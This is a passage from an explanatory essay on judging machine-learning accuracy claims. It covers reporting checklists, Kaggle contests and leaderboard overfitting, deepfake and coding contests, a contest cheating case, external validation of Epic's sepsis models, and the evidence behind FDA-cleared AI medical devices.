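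The defence works well for papers about training methods but badly for papers that recommend a particular model for use. It doesn't justify leaving out an interval in either case, since an interval takes one line and makes a shared score easier to compare. Where a field has a good second dataset, researchers could also agree to report scores on both, which would keep the comparison simple and test at least one change of data source.

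### Whether checklists have changed practice

Several conferences now make authors fill in a checklist, including the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, which introduced its checklist in 2019. *Cluster Frequency Conformal Prediction for Local Coverage* (2026), a paper on measuring uncertainty, reproduces the NeurIPS checklist's statistics question, on whether the paper reports "error bars suitably and correctly defined" or similar information. Authors should answer "yes" only if they give error bars, intervals or significance tests at least for the experiments behind their main claims, and they should also explain how they calculated them. The question is about precision, so an author can truthfully answer "yes" without testing the model on any new kind of data.

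Authors can also decide that a question doesn't apply. Christodoulou and colleagues quote figures from the 2019 conference, where authors judged error bars "not applicable" to their results in 36% of papers. Some of these papers were presumably theoretical, but authors saw value in clearly defining their metrics and statistics in 87% of all papers, so many of the 36% must have had measured results.

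*The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) comes closest to measuring the effect of checklists. It tracks how often papers at five AI conferences from 2014 to 2024 documented seven details that others need to repeat an experiment, which gives 35 trends, one for each detail at each conference. Documentation was already improving before the checklists. If they had sped up that improvement, most of the trends should have become steeper afterwards, but only 15 did. The main exception was the description of the hardware, which improved faster after the checklists, especially at NeurIPS.

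This test could miss a real benefit, because once most papers report a detail, the share reporting it can't keep rising at the same rate. It also measures documentation rather than robustness. But it rules out the simplest account of the checklists' success, that reporting began to improve only after they were introduced.

The results for language-processing conferences are similar. Magnusson and colleagues found that reporting rose at first and then hardly changed over the next year. Of the reviewers who gave feedback, 59.9% found the checklist somewhat useful, 17.0% very useful and 23.2% not useful. Some authors didn't take it seriously and gave the same answer to every question, either all "yes" or all "no", according to *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (2026).

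MICCAI's reproducibility checklist is the clearest example of a checklist that didn't work. One of its items is a measure of variation, such as error bars, alongside the average result, but more than half of the conference's segmentation papers in 2023 gave no such measure.

*Bridging the gap*, a paper on how to review medical AI studies, says that the 2024 guideline TRIPOD+AI and similar ones have substantially improved reporting and the assessment of bias. Any such improvement hasn't yet made external validation common. Of the 169 kidney studies that Suleiman and colleagues reviewed, 21 had external validation and 112 appeared in 2024 or later. Even if all 21 were among those 112, fewer than one in five of the recent studies would have been externally validated. Suleiman and colleagues also judged 164 of the 169 evaluations to be at high risk of bias and none at low risk. It's too early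 to call TRIPOD+AI a failure, because some of the recent authors had probably finished their work before it came out. A related guideline for clinical trials of AI, CONSORT-AI, has had only limited adoption, according to *Artificial intelligence in mental health care*.

A reporting guideline can get authors to describe the tests they ran, but a team that tested its model at only one hospital can comply fully by saying so. Readers then at least learn what is missing. Getting more teams to run robustness tests would probably take a firmer rule, such as a journal policy of rejecting claims about clinical use that lack results from a second hospital.

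### What to look for in a single paper

A reader can learn most of what matters from the abstract, the main results table and the paragraph that describes the data:

- **The claim.** "Our method learns better from these images" needs a fair comparison. "Our model detects pneumonia" needs evidence from hospitals that supplied no training data.
- **The source of the test data.** A random split of one collection is a same-distribution test, whatever the authors call it. If they call a dataset "external", it's worth checking that it isn't another edition of the training data or a later batch from the same hospital.
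- **The lead and the number of test cases.** A lead of 1 point on 500 images is close to a tie unless the authors give a paired test. Bold type in a table means only that the number is the largest.
- **The meaning of "±".** It may be a standard deviation or a standard error, over runs or over patients. For ten runs, the standard error is about a third of the standard deviation. Of the MICCAI papers that gave a standard deviation, 61.7% didn't explain how they had calculated it.
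- **The choice of robustness tests.** One mild type of artificial noise is much weaker evidence than a standard set of corruptions or a second hospital. The worst result is usually more informative than the average.
- **The checklist, if there is one.** The explanation after each answer is more useful than the "yes". An answer such as "95% intervals over five data splits, Section 4" takes a minute to check.

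Suppose the X-ray team's paper reports 95% accuracy on images from the team's own hospital and mentions no other data. The classifier's accuracy elsewhere is then unknown. The omission is hardly evidence that the classifier is fragile, because most papers leave out tests on outside data.

Now suppose a rival paper reports 95% accuracy at its own hospital and 90% at a second one. The first paper reports no result from a second hospital, but its classifier might also score 90% or lower there, so the missing figure is not a reason to prefer it. Readers who mark down the rival for publishing the lower figure give the next team a reason to leave it out.

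## What a competition score shows, and how contest rules shape it

Researchers writing a paper choose their own test data and decide which results to publish. In a machine-learning contest, an organiser makes both decisions and scores every team on the same examples. Entrants can't leave out a bad result, but they also have no reason to work on anything the organiser doesn't score. Most contests score only accuracy, or a similar measure, on data from one source.

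### Public and private leaderboards

Kaggle, a Google subsidiary that runs the best-known contests, normally publishes training examples with their answers and test examples without them. It randomly divides the test examples into a public part and a private part, and doesn't tell teams which examples are in which. Teams upload predictions for the whole test set, and a leaderboard visible to everyone ranks them by their scores on the public part. After the deadline, Kaggle reveals the scores on the private part, which decide the prizes. The public part is in effect a validation set and the private part a test set.

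The rules usually limit how many entries a team can submit per day, and each team picks one or two final entries before anyone sees a private score. In some contests, teams submit code, and the organiser runs it on data the teams never see. But the chatbot leaderboards that companies quote in their marketing have no deadline and no final test.

Prizes depend on rank, so a tiny lead is worth as much as a large one. Facebook ran the Deepfake Detection Challenge on Kaggle in 2019 and 2020, with $1 million in prizes for software that could recognise videos in which a computer had swapped someone's face. Meta's *Deepfake Detection Challenge Results* (2020) gives the winner's score as 0.42798 and the runner-up's as 0.42842, where lower is better. On that metric, the winner gave the right answer a probability about 0.04% higher on average.

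### What the rules reward

Averaging the predictions of several networks (an ensemble) usually gains some accuracy, because their errors partly cancel. If the errors of each of *k* networks have variance *σ*², and the errors of any two have correlation *ρ*, the average has an error variance of

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}\right)$$

With a correlation of 0.6, five networks cut the variance by 32% and a hundred cut it by 40%. A contest that ranks by score alone rewards going from five networks to a hundred, although few users would want to run twenty times as many networks for that gain. The deepfake contest did limit running time. Each entry had 90 hours to process 10,000 videos, or about 32 seconds per video, according to *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* (Dolhansky, Bitton and colleagues, 2020). But a team gained nothing by finishing sooner, and the fifth-placed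 team used seven models.

Contests also reward any pattern that the training and test data share, whether or not it exists elsewhere. Shperber (2017) recalls in *What I've learned from Kaggle's fisheries competition* that entrants in a 2017 contest to identify fish from cameras on fishing boats found that a standard network got about 99% on the training images but did much worse on the leaderboard. A likely reason is that many images came from the same few boats, so the network could use the deck as a shortcut. If the test images had come from those boats too, the shortcut would have raised the entrants' scores.

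A contest rewards robustness only if its test data require it. Suppose one X-ray classifier gets 95.0% of ordinary images and 70% of dark ones right, and another gets 94.8% and 90%. If the contest has only ordinary images, the first wins. The second would have the higher expected score if at least 1% of the test images were dark.

The choice of metric matters in the same way. Dolhansky and colleagues note that fewer than one in a million videos on a real website may be deepfakes, so a useful detector must raise very few false alarms. They still ranked entries by a general measure of the predicted probabilities, partly because a measure that reflected the real rate of deepfakes was too noisy.

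### Climbing a leaderboard without looking at the data

In 2015 Moritz Hardt showed that someone could rise up a public leaderboard without using the data at all. For a contest with two possible answers, the method is:

1. Submit many random lists of answers, for example by tossing a coin for every image.
2. Keep the lists that score above 50% on the public leaderboard.
3. For each image, submit the answer that most of the kept lists give.

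Suppose a hospital runs a contest with 1,000 X-rays, 300 of them in the public part. A random list's public score has a standard deviation of 2.9 points, so the lists above 50% average about 52.3%. Each kept list is therefore slightly better than a coin toss on every public X-ray, and a majority vote of hundreds of them is much better. In general, a kept list is right on a public image with probability of about 1/2 + 0.4/√*n*, where *n* is the number of public images. About half of the *k* lists survive, and the majority vote has an expected public score of roughly

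$$\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{k}{\pi n}}\right)$$

With 700 random lists of answers and 300 public X-rays, the score on the public X-rays is 81%. The same answers would score about 50% on the 700 private X-rays, because the leaderboard gave no information about them.

An entrant can also start from two good models and choose randomly between their answers. Hardt tried this on a simulation of the Heritage Health Prize, a two-year contest with a $3 million prize fund. He didn't have the real answers, so he modeled them. In the simulation, 700 submissions moved an entrant from about 150th place to 6th on the public leaderboard, and one team in the real contest made 671. The trick couldn't have won any money, since the private scores decided the prizes. But honest teams can do a milder version by accident if they keep every change that raises their public score.

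Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, designed the update rule mentioned earlier to resist this attack. The leaderboard shows each team a score $R_t$ after its *t*-th entry, which has a measured accuracy of $S_t$:

$$R_t = \begin{cases} S_t \text{, rounded to the nearest } \eta & \text{if } S_t > R_{t-1} + \eta \\ R_{t-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here *η* is the margin that counts as a clear improvement. With 300 public X-rays and a margin of 5 points, someone submitting 700 random lists would probably see their score change two or three times at most. They couldn't tell which of the other lists were above 50%, so they would have almost nothing to combine. The drawback is that an honest team that improves from 90% to 93% also sees no change.

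Blum and Hardt proved that this method keeps the leaderboard accurate even when teams base each entry on earlier scores, and they tested it on submissions from a Kaggle contest. The guarantee needs a lot of data. In the original version, halving the possible error takes eight times as many test examples. Hardt's *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017) analyses a version with added randomness, which takes 5.7 times as many. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), extra accounts weaken the protection because the number of test examples needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts an entrant controls.

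### Oakden-Rayner's argument against medical contests

Luck affects the final ranking even with a private test set. Luke Oakden-Rayner, an Australian radiologist, argued this in his 2019 essay *AI competitions don't produce useful models*, comparing a contest to 100 people who each toss a fair coin ten times. Each person has about a 5% chance of getting eight or more heads, which would look like evidence of a special coin, but the chance that at least one of them does is more than 99%. If 100 teams each submit one model once, the winner may likewise be the luckiest team.

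A better model also doesn't always win. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, ten flips will give eight or more heads only 17% of the time, so the coin will often get fewer heads than a fair one.

Oakden-Rayner then estimated how many test cases several contests would have needed. In a contest to outline collapsed lungs in X-rays, the winning team received $30,000 for a Dice score 0.0014 above that of the second team, which received nothing. By his calculation, showing that this lead was real would take 920,000 cases, or 2.6 million after a Bonferroni correction for 500 entries. The contest had about 3,200. He concluded that the winner could be distinguished only from teams in 192nd place or lower. In a contest to detect pneumonia, with 3,000 test images, the winner could be distinguished only from teams in 30th place or lower.

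After the essay spread beyond his usual readers, Oakden-Rayner added corrections. He wrote that the statistics were wrong but "meant to be wrong in the right direction", and that better ones would need information that leaderboards don't publish. He had written the essay in a day and regretted it. He used "useful" to describe trained models that work on new patients, so he wasn't denying that contests can produce useful network designs.

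The main statistical error makes his numbers much too large. His figure of 920,000 is what one gets by treating a Dice score of about 0.87 as a proportion of correct answers and assuming the two models were tested on separate groups of patients. Both models outlined the same X-rays, so a paired comparison is possible. If the difference between their Dice scores had a standard deviation of 0.1 across X-rays, about 40,000 cases would be enough, which is still over ten times what the contest had. His point about first and second place therefore still holds, but the claim that the winner can't be distinguished from the 191st team probably doesn't.

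### The analysis of 120 Kaggle contests

Oakden-Rayner also suspected that years of competition on ImageNet had produced little but "crowdsourced overfitting". Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues tested for this kind of overfitting on Kaggle in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019). They compared public and private scores in 120 classification contests with at least 1,000 submissions each. Teams could adapt to the public score but not to the private one, so overfitting to the public examples should make their private scores lower than their public ones.

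For contests scored by accuracy, the researchers checked all the submissions and then the top 10%, and tested whether the differences were larger than chance would produce. They found little or no overfitting in most contests. Among the best submissions, any overfitting typically affected accuracy by less than 1 percentage point.

Most of the exceptions had an obvious fault. In a contest on decoding brain activity, the test data came from seven people, with different people in the public and private parts. Another contest had only 100 private examples, too few for a precise score. At least ten of the 34 accuracy contests were university coursework, where entrants may have had less reason to pursue small improvements in their scores, but the large contests with prizes gave similar results.

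This is good evidence against widespread overfitting to public leaderboards. It doesn't contradict Oakden-Rayner's argument about winners, because a contest can have a lucky winner without overfitting. Suppose 100 teams enter the X-ray contest and all their classifiers would get 90% right on an endless supply of images from that hospital. With 700 private images and the correlation of 0.6 between models' errors found earlier, the best private score will be about 91.8%, and the winner's lead will be due entirely to luck. Public and private scores will still agree on average, so Roelofs and colleagues' method would correctly find no overfitting.

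Neither figure estimates accuracy at another hospital. Kaggle usually splits one collection at random, so the private X-rays come from the same scanners and patients as the public ones and were labelled in the same way. Roelofs and colleagues excluded changes in the data from their study for this reason. After seeing contests with badly split data, they suggested that such changes may be a bigger problem than reusing a test set.

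Seven prize-winning fracture models missed many more fractures in the Toronto test than in the contest, which is the best evidence in this case on whether winning medical models work elsewhere. Contest entries can still be a good starting point. DrivenData's *Life beyond the leaderboard* describes an application that grew out of a contest, identifies animals in wildlife videos and now has over 350 users. Another contest led to a tool that helps water managers use satellite images to find harmful algae. DrivenData runs contests and chose its own success stories, and its staff developed the algae tool with NASA and state agencies after the contest ended. So the examples support the weaker claim that contests produce useful methods.

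### The Deepfake Detection Challenge

Facebook's deepfake contest included videos in its final test from a source that its public leaderboard did not use. The leaderboard used 4,000 videos of paid actors, half of them deepfakes. The hidden final test had 10,000 videos. Half were of the same type, but with new actors and some new visual effects, and the other half came from the internet.

Among the 2,114 teams, the best accuracy was 82.56% on the public videos and 65.18% on the hidden ones. Two different models got these scores, so the 17-point gap doesn't measure how much either model's accuracy fell.

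The contest ranked models by log loss, which is

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the right answer for video *i*. Lower is better, and a program that always answers "50%" gets 0.693. The table gives the log loss of the five winners on each half of the hidden test.

| Team | Public rank | Actors' videos | Internet videos | Whole hidden test |
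|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selim Seferbekov | 4 | 0.198 | 0.661 | 0.4279 |
| WM | 37 | 0.179 | 0.681 | 0.4284 |
| NTechLab | 6 | 0.170 | 0.704 | 0.4345 |
| Eighteen Years Old | 10 | 0.188 | 0.683 | 0.4347 |
| The Medics | 17 | 0.216 | 0.662 | 0.4371 |

All five did well on new videos of the familiar type, so they would have looked excellent on the private test of an ordinary Kaggle contest. On internet videos, their scores were close to that of a constant guess for every video, and NTechLab's was worse. They could still tell real from fake to some extent (the best AUC was 0.734), but log loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily. With a threshold low enough to catch 90% of the fake internet videos, the winner was right about only 54% of the videos it flagged as fake. If half of the internet videos were fake, as in the test overall, it also flagged about 77% of the genuine ones.

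If Facebook had used only actors' videos, NTechLab would have beaten the other four winning teams. The five teams' order on actors' videos is almost the reverse of their order on internet videos. This is partly because the comparison includes only winners, whose totals were nearly equal, so a team that did better on one half of the test had to do worse on the other. Across all the entries, Dolhansky and colleagues found that models that scored well on actors' videos tended to score well on internet videos too. The broad ranking of the ImageNet models also carried over better than the order at the top.

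Rules about conduct also affected the result. Synced's *Facebook and Kaggle Face Backlash After Disqualifying Apparent ‘Deepfake Detection Challenge’ Winner* (2020) reports complaints after the organisers disqualified the apparent winner in a dispute over its use of outside training data.

### The K Prize

Organisers can also collect the test data after entries close, so nobody can train on the answers. *Konwinski Prize* (Konwinski, 2024) did this for programming, offering $1 million for the first open-source system to solve 90% of a new set of tasks like those in SWE-bench. Konwinski wanted to know how the SWE-bench leaderboard would look if nobody could see the test.

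Konwinski (2025) explains in *K Prize round one closed; what's next* that the first round closed in March 2025 with 616 teams, and that the organisers then began to gather problem reports from software projects. The winner solved 7.5% of the tasks and received $50,000, according to Digital Watch's *New benchmark exposes limits of current AI tools*. Later in 2025, the best published score on SWE-bench Verified was about 75%.

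The difference can't be attributed to contamination alone. Semafor's *Databricks co-founder offers $1 million prize to solve AI coding problems* reports that entrants had to use open-weight models and that the prize was meant to encourage small systems, whereas the SWE-bench leaders were mostly large commercial models. The new tasks may also have been harder. Measuring the effect of contamination would require running the same systems on both sets of tasks. The 7.5% score also doesn't show what current models can do.

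### Cheating in the PetFinder contest

A hidden test protects a contest only if the answers aren't available elsewhere. PetFinder.my, a Malaysian pet adoption site, ran a Kaggle contest to predict how quickly animals would find homes, and planned to use the winning models to improve its listings. Vice's *Data Science Community Rocked by Pet Adoption Contest Cheating Scandal* reports that the winning team, BestPetting, obtained the test answers, probably by copying them from PetFinder.my or Kaggle. The team hid the answers in its code under ordinary-looking function names and used them for only one pet in ten, to avoid a suspiciously perfect result.

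Nobody noticed the hidden answers for nine months, until Benjamin Minixhofer, a teenager who had come sixth, found them while helping the site put the winning models to use. He calculated that BestPetting would have scored about 0.43 without them and come roughly 100th. Vice gives the winning score as 0.912 out of 1, which doesn't fit the rest of the story, because correcting a random tenth of the answers would raise 0.43 only to about 0.48 on this contest's scale.

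Kaggle disqualified the team and permanently banned the member it considered mainly responsible, who said he was motivated by Kaggle's ranking points, not the $10,000. Minixhofer wanted Kaggle to make all winning code public. Kaggle could also have defended against the cheating by scoring the finalists on animals listed after the deadline, which would have worked however well the team had hidden the answers.

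### Kaggle's case for contests

In 2025, Kaggle staff argued at the International Conference on Machine Learning that AI contests should be the "gold standard" for evaluating generative AI. They think leakage and contamination are the hardest problems in such evaluation, and that contest organisers have spent years learning to prevent them because some entrants cheat. Kaggle runs contests as a business, so it would benefit if researchers agreed.

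The argument is strong on leakage, because the K Prize's rules would have prevented the contamination that helped persuade OpenAI to give up on SWE-bench Verified. Hidden tasks matter in other areas too. ARC Prize (2026) reports that in a 2026 contest on unfamiliar computer games, a leading entrant said results on the public games were a poor guide to the leaderboard.

But a contest with no leaks can still have the wrong test data. Under the usual rules, most of the deepfake models' results on internet videos would never have come to light. Organisers' safeguards against cheating can also fail for months, as they did in PetFinder. In generative AI contests, most leading commercial systems can't take part if the rules require entrants to hand over their models. Without that rule, the organiser has to send the questions to the companies, as with any private test set. When each round uses new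 tasks, it's also hard to tell whether models have improved or the tasks have become easier, unless someone runs the old models on the new tasks.

A well-run contest is probably the best way to compare systems on one task without leakage, but it is the best evidence about robustness only if the organiser designs it to test robustness.

### Rules that reward robustness

An organiser who wants robust models can change several rules, each at a price.

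| Rule | Benefit | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Take the final test data from places that supplied no training data | Shortcuts from the training data stop earning points | New data and labels; one new source may favour some models by luck |
| Collect the test data after the deadline | Nobody can have trained on the answers | Months of delay; difficulty varies between rounds |
| Add kinds of damage that entrants don't know about | Teams can't prepare for only a fixed list | Artificial damage may not resemble real faults |
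| Score the worst condition as well as the average | A model can't hide one serious weakness | Needs many examples of each condition |
| Split the prize between teams that a paired test can't separate | Less reward for luck | No single winner to publicise |
| Limit running time and give credit for speed | Huge ensembles lose their advantage | May exclude slow models that are more accurate |
| Run and inspect the winners' code before paying | Makes cheating harder | Staff time, and some teams won't share code |
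| Allow one entry on the final test, at short notice | Little chance to tune on it | A simple mistake can ruin a good entry |

Scoring a classifier on its worst condition is noisier than it may seem. Suppose a classifier is 90% accurate under each of five conditions, and the organiser tests it on 200 images per condition. Its lowest measured accuracy will average about 87.5% through chance alone. The organiser would need over 1,200 images per condition to bring that average within 1 point of 90%.

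Demanding rules also drive entrants away. The fisheries contest released 12,000 new test images a week before the deadline, and only about 300 of its 2,300 competitors submitted anything for them. A simple benchmark model beat most of the competitors.

A 2026 deepfake detection contest used many of the rules in the table. *Robust Deepfake Detection, NTIRE 2026 Challenge* (Hopf, Timofte and colleagues, 2026) describes how 337 participants prepared for images with unknown kinds of damage. They received 1,000 training images with common faults such as noise, blur and heavy compression, and could add public data. The public test of 1,000 images added rarer damage, such as a faint enlarged copy of the picture laid over it, and a new method of making fakes. Teams had 24 hours and could submit only once.

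The organisers then ran the leading teams' code on 1,000 private images, with another way of making fakes and two more kinds of damage. This second test took precedence in the ranking. The table gives the AUC of the seven teams on both tests.

| Final rank | Team | Public test | Private test | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ShallowReal | 0.922 | 0.917 | 0.005 |
| 2 | INTSIG | 0.890 | 0.882 | 0.008 |
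| 3 | AntInternational | 0.923 | 0.869 | 0.054 |
| 4 | HCMUS-Aqua | 0.878 | 0.852 | 0.025 |
| 5 | acvlab | 0.846 | 0.801 | 0.045 |
| 6 | Reagvis Lab | 0.843 | 0.793 | 0.050 |
| 7 | Hit Virlab | 0.842 | 0.762 | 0.080 |

On the public test, AntInternational led ShallowReal by less than 0.002. This is a tie, because an AUC near 0.9 has a margin of error of about 0.02 with this many images. On the private test, AntInternational was nearly 0.05 behind ShallowReal. The extra conditions separated two models that had looked equal, and a contest without them would have given the prize to the less robust one. ShallowReal's private-test lead of 0.034 over the second team is also unlikely to be due to chance.

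The rules didn't stop teams from using large ensembles. INTSIG combined five networks and HCMUS-Aqua combined three streams of analysis, but ShallowReal won with a single network trained on images of widely varying resolution. Hopf and colleagues saw no major changes in rank between the two tests, so they don't suspect that anyone had trained on the public one, although they couldn't rule out that teams had labelled its images by hand.

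All the images came from one collection of celebrity videos, and the organisers added the damage artificially. The contest is good evidence that ShallowReal's model copes with unfamiliar damage to images like these. A website that wanted to use the model would still need to test it on its own users' uploads. It would also need to choose a threshold, since AUC doesn't determine one.

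## Checking accuracy claims made by companies

Unlike a contest entrant, a company that sells a model usually chooses its own test data and can withhold any result. A buyer therefore has to work out what the company measured and what it may have left out.

### What a seller gains from a high score

Suppose the X-ray team starts a company. "95% accurate" fits in an advertisement, and buyers can compare it with a rival's 93%. Like researchers who publish papers, the company has little to gain from publishing a stress test. If it alone admits that its classifier gets only 80% of dark images right, buyers may prefer a rival's product that does even worse on those images.

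*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, by Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), describes further pressures on sellers of medical AI. Investors in start-ups reward regulatory clearance far more than evidence that patients benefit, and insurers often pay for cleared devices with or without it. Large trials are slow and expensive, and they may fail.

Sellers have reason to test carefully, because a disappointing product can lose them repeat customers and a false claim can bring a lawsuit or a regulator's order. Both incentives are weak when failures are hard to trace. For example, radiologists also miss some cases of pneumonia, so a hospital may never notice that its classifier misses more than the seller promised.

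Companies also run tests they don't publish, so a brochure with few results doesn't prove that a company did little testing. Some publish results that make their headline scores easier to judge. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because those flaws might have been in the model's training data, OpenAI also tested it on flaws from the previous three months. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified while scores on it were still rising.

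Companies can also change published figures after a launch. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI raised some of Astra's scores and altered others after releasing the model. A correction can be legitimate, but a buyer should keep a dated copy of any figure that matters to a purchase.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the patient's own organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic, whose software stores patient records for many American hospitals, released a tool that gives every patient a sepsis risk score every 15 minutes. The tool uses logistic regression, not a neural network, but it is one of the clearest cases of an outside test finding lower accuracy than a company claimed. According to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care*, the tool didn't need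 FDA review, and nobody had to report its performance centrally.

Epic developed and tested the model on 405,000 patient encounters and reported in its documents an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, which tested it on 38,455 stays in their own hospitals. The AUC was 0.63 (confidence interval 0.62 to 0.64). The table shows the results when a score of 6 or more counted as an alert. The totals, alerts and missed cases come from the study, and the other counts are calculated from them by subtraction.

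| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |
| Total | 6,971 | 31,484 | 38,455 |

The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were right. It also added little to what doctors already knew. Of the 843 patients with sepsis it found, 183 had not received antibiotics in time. Staff would have had to check about 38 alerts to find one such patient. These 183 were 7% of all the sepsis patients, not 7% of the patients whom doctors had missed, as some news reports wrote.

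Epic replied that the researchers had skipped the tuning that hospitals should do before using the model. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that the company considered the threshold low, suited to a team that wants to check many patients, and said doctors and nurses should use a higher one. Epic also pointed out that the model would probably have caught those 183 patients. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* adds that Epic denied being secretive, saying customers could see the formula and the accuracy figures.

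The choice of threshold doesn't account for the model's poor performance. A higher threshold would have reduced the false alarms, but the model would then have missed more than 67% of the sepsis cases. The threshold also can't explain the low AUC, because AUC doesn't depend on which threshold is chosen.

The gap arose mainly because Epic and the Michigan team defined sepsis and its onset differently. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh explains that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had dated its onset from when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of American health agencies and excluded scores generated after a clinician had stepped in. Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition wasn't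 the one that mattered to hospitals or patients.

A later study measured how much the timing matters. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a test on 77,000 patients, nearly 5% of whom had sepsis:

| Scores included | AUC |
|---|---|
| The whole hospital stay | 0.87 |
| Only before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 |
| Only before anyone ordered a blood culture | 0.53 |

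A coin toss would get an AUC of 0.5. The researchers suspect that the model picked up signs of what doctors already suspected, such as the tests they ordered. The study that predicted high blood pressure from data on blood-pressure drugs had much the same problem. Even a correctly calculated AUC of 0.87 can be almost no evidence that a model gives early warning.

Widespread use wasn't good evidence of quality either. *Epic pays hospitals that use its EHR algorithms, report finds* (Becker's Hospital Review) summarises an investigation by the news site STAT, which found that Epic had paid health systems up to $1 million for adopting its algorithms. Epic replied that the programme was voluntary and that hospitals could qualify with another company's sepsis model. It also said that deaths from sepsis had fallen by 22% at one customer and 7% at another after they introduced its model.

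The alert could have caused those falls in deaths even if the model predicts poorly, since it may prompt staff to act sooner on a patient they were already worried about. But hospitals that install a sepsis alert often train staff and change procedures at the same time, which could also reduce deaths. A randomised comparison would be much better evidence of the alert's effect than a fall in deaths.

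### Epic's second model

Epic released a new sepsis model in 2022. According to *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (Becker's Hospital Review), Epic began work on it in February 2021, about four months before the Michigan study came out, so the study can't have prompted the project. The new model uses Sepsis-3, an international definition based on organ damage and suspected infection, and hospitals can retrain it on their own records.

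*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the model on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems, each of which had retrained it. For each site, the study used the threshold that caught 60% of the sepsis cases.

| Site | AUC | Threshold | Specificity | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
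| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 83% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 88% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 94% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 96% | 20% |

Epic's own tests at three sites had given AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86, so this time the company's figures were about right, or even low. The old model's AUC at the four sites ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. The new model's AUCs fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90, when the researchers counted only scores from before doctors showed any suspicion.

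A hospital can't simply copy another's threshold. A threshold of 14 caught 60% of cases in Michigan, while a threshold of 37 caught the same share at Emory. Michigan would have caught fewer cases with a threshold of 37.

The 60% also excludes patients who developed sepsis in the first hour. Wong and colleagues left them out because the model is unreliable during that time if no blood count is available. In Michigan, these patients made up 30% of the sepsis cases. If the model can't help them, it catches about 0.6 × 0.7, or 42%, of all cases there. False alarms also remained a problem. Across the four sites, staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours.

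Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, tested the new model before deciding whether to use it. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) describes a silent trial, in which the software scored real patients but no clinician saw the scores. Over about six months and 198,494 visits, the same scores had an AUC of 0.89 under the Sepsis-3 definition, 0.94 under the definition used for American hospital quality reports, and 0.85 under one used for public health monitoring.

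The mix of patients mattered even more than the definition. In about two thirds of the visits, the emergency department sent the patient home, and very few of these patients had sepsis. Among patients admitted through the emergency department, the Sepsis-3 AUC was 0.75 instead of 0.89. A seller could truthfully quote either figure, but a doctor on a ward needs the lower one.

In August 2025, 95 organisations were using the new model, and more than 100 still had the old one.

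### The evidence behind cleared medical devices

Most AI medical devices, unlike Epic's tool, have passed FDA review. The FDA reviewed nearly all of them through a process called 510(k), in which the maker shows that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. This process doesn't require a new trial on patients.

Public summaries of the FDA's decisions often leave out basic facts about testing. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* examined 691 devices cleared up to 2023. The summaries gave the sample size for 47% of them, the test sites for 18% and the patients' demographics for 4.5%. The median reported sample size was 300, which is too small to estimate accuracy precisely, let alone sensitivity.

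*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) examines how many of 903 devices authorised up to August 2024 had a clinical performance study, and how many their makers later recalled.

| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 505 (56%) | 2.6% |
| No | 218 (24%) | 7.8% |
| Information missing | 180 (20%) | 7.2% |

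Of 1,357 devices authorised up to 5 December 2025, Abulibdeh and colleagues linked only 34 (2.5%) to a registered trial. Twelve had posted results, and three had a main outcome that matters directly to patients, such as death or serious illness.

The two counts are compatible because they cover different evidence. A study that runs a classifier on stored X-rays can count as a clinical performance study, but researchers rarely register such work as a trial. Abulibdeh and colleagues also found trials through links on FDA pages, so they would have missed any that the FDA's summary didn't link to. The 56% is more relevant to whether anyone measured a device's accuracy, and the 2.5% to whether anyone tested its effect on patients.

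Some of the missing evidence probably exists but hasn't been published. *Rigor and transparency in FDA authorization of AI-enabled medical devices* argues that critics often mistake a lack of published detail for a lack of testing. The people who wrote it have developed several cleared devices, so they have an interest in defending the process, but they also know what the FDA asks for in private. Abulibdeh and colleagues accept that missing publications don't prove weak oversight. A hospital can ask the seller for any unpublished studies.

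The recall rates in the table are weaker evidence for testing than they seem. Makers recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with hardware and 2.1% of those that were software alone, so faulty hardware may have caused some of the recalls. After adjusting for such differences, Ren and colleagues estimated that devices with missing information had 1.39 times the recall risk of those with a study, but the interval around that estimate (0.84 to 3.52) includes 1, which would mean no difference.

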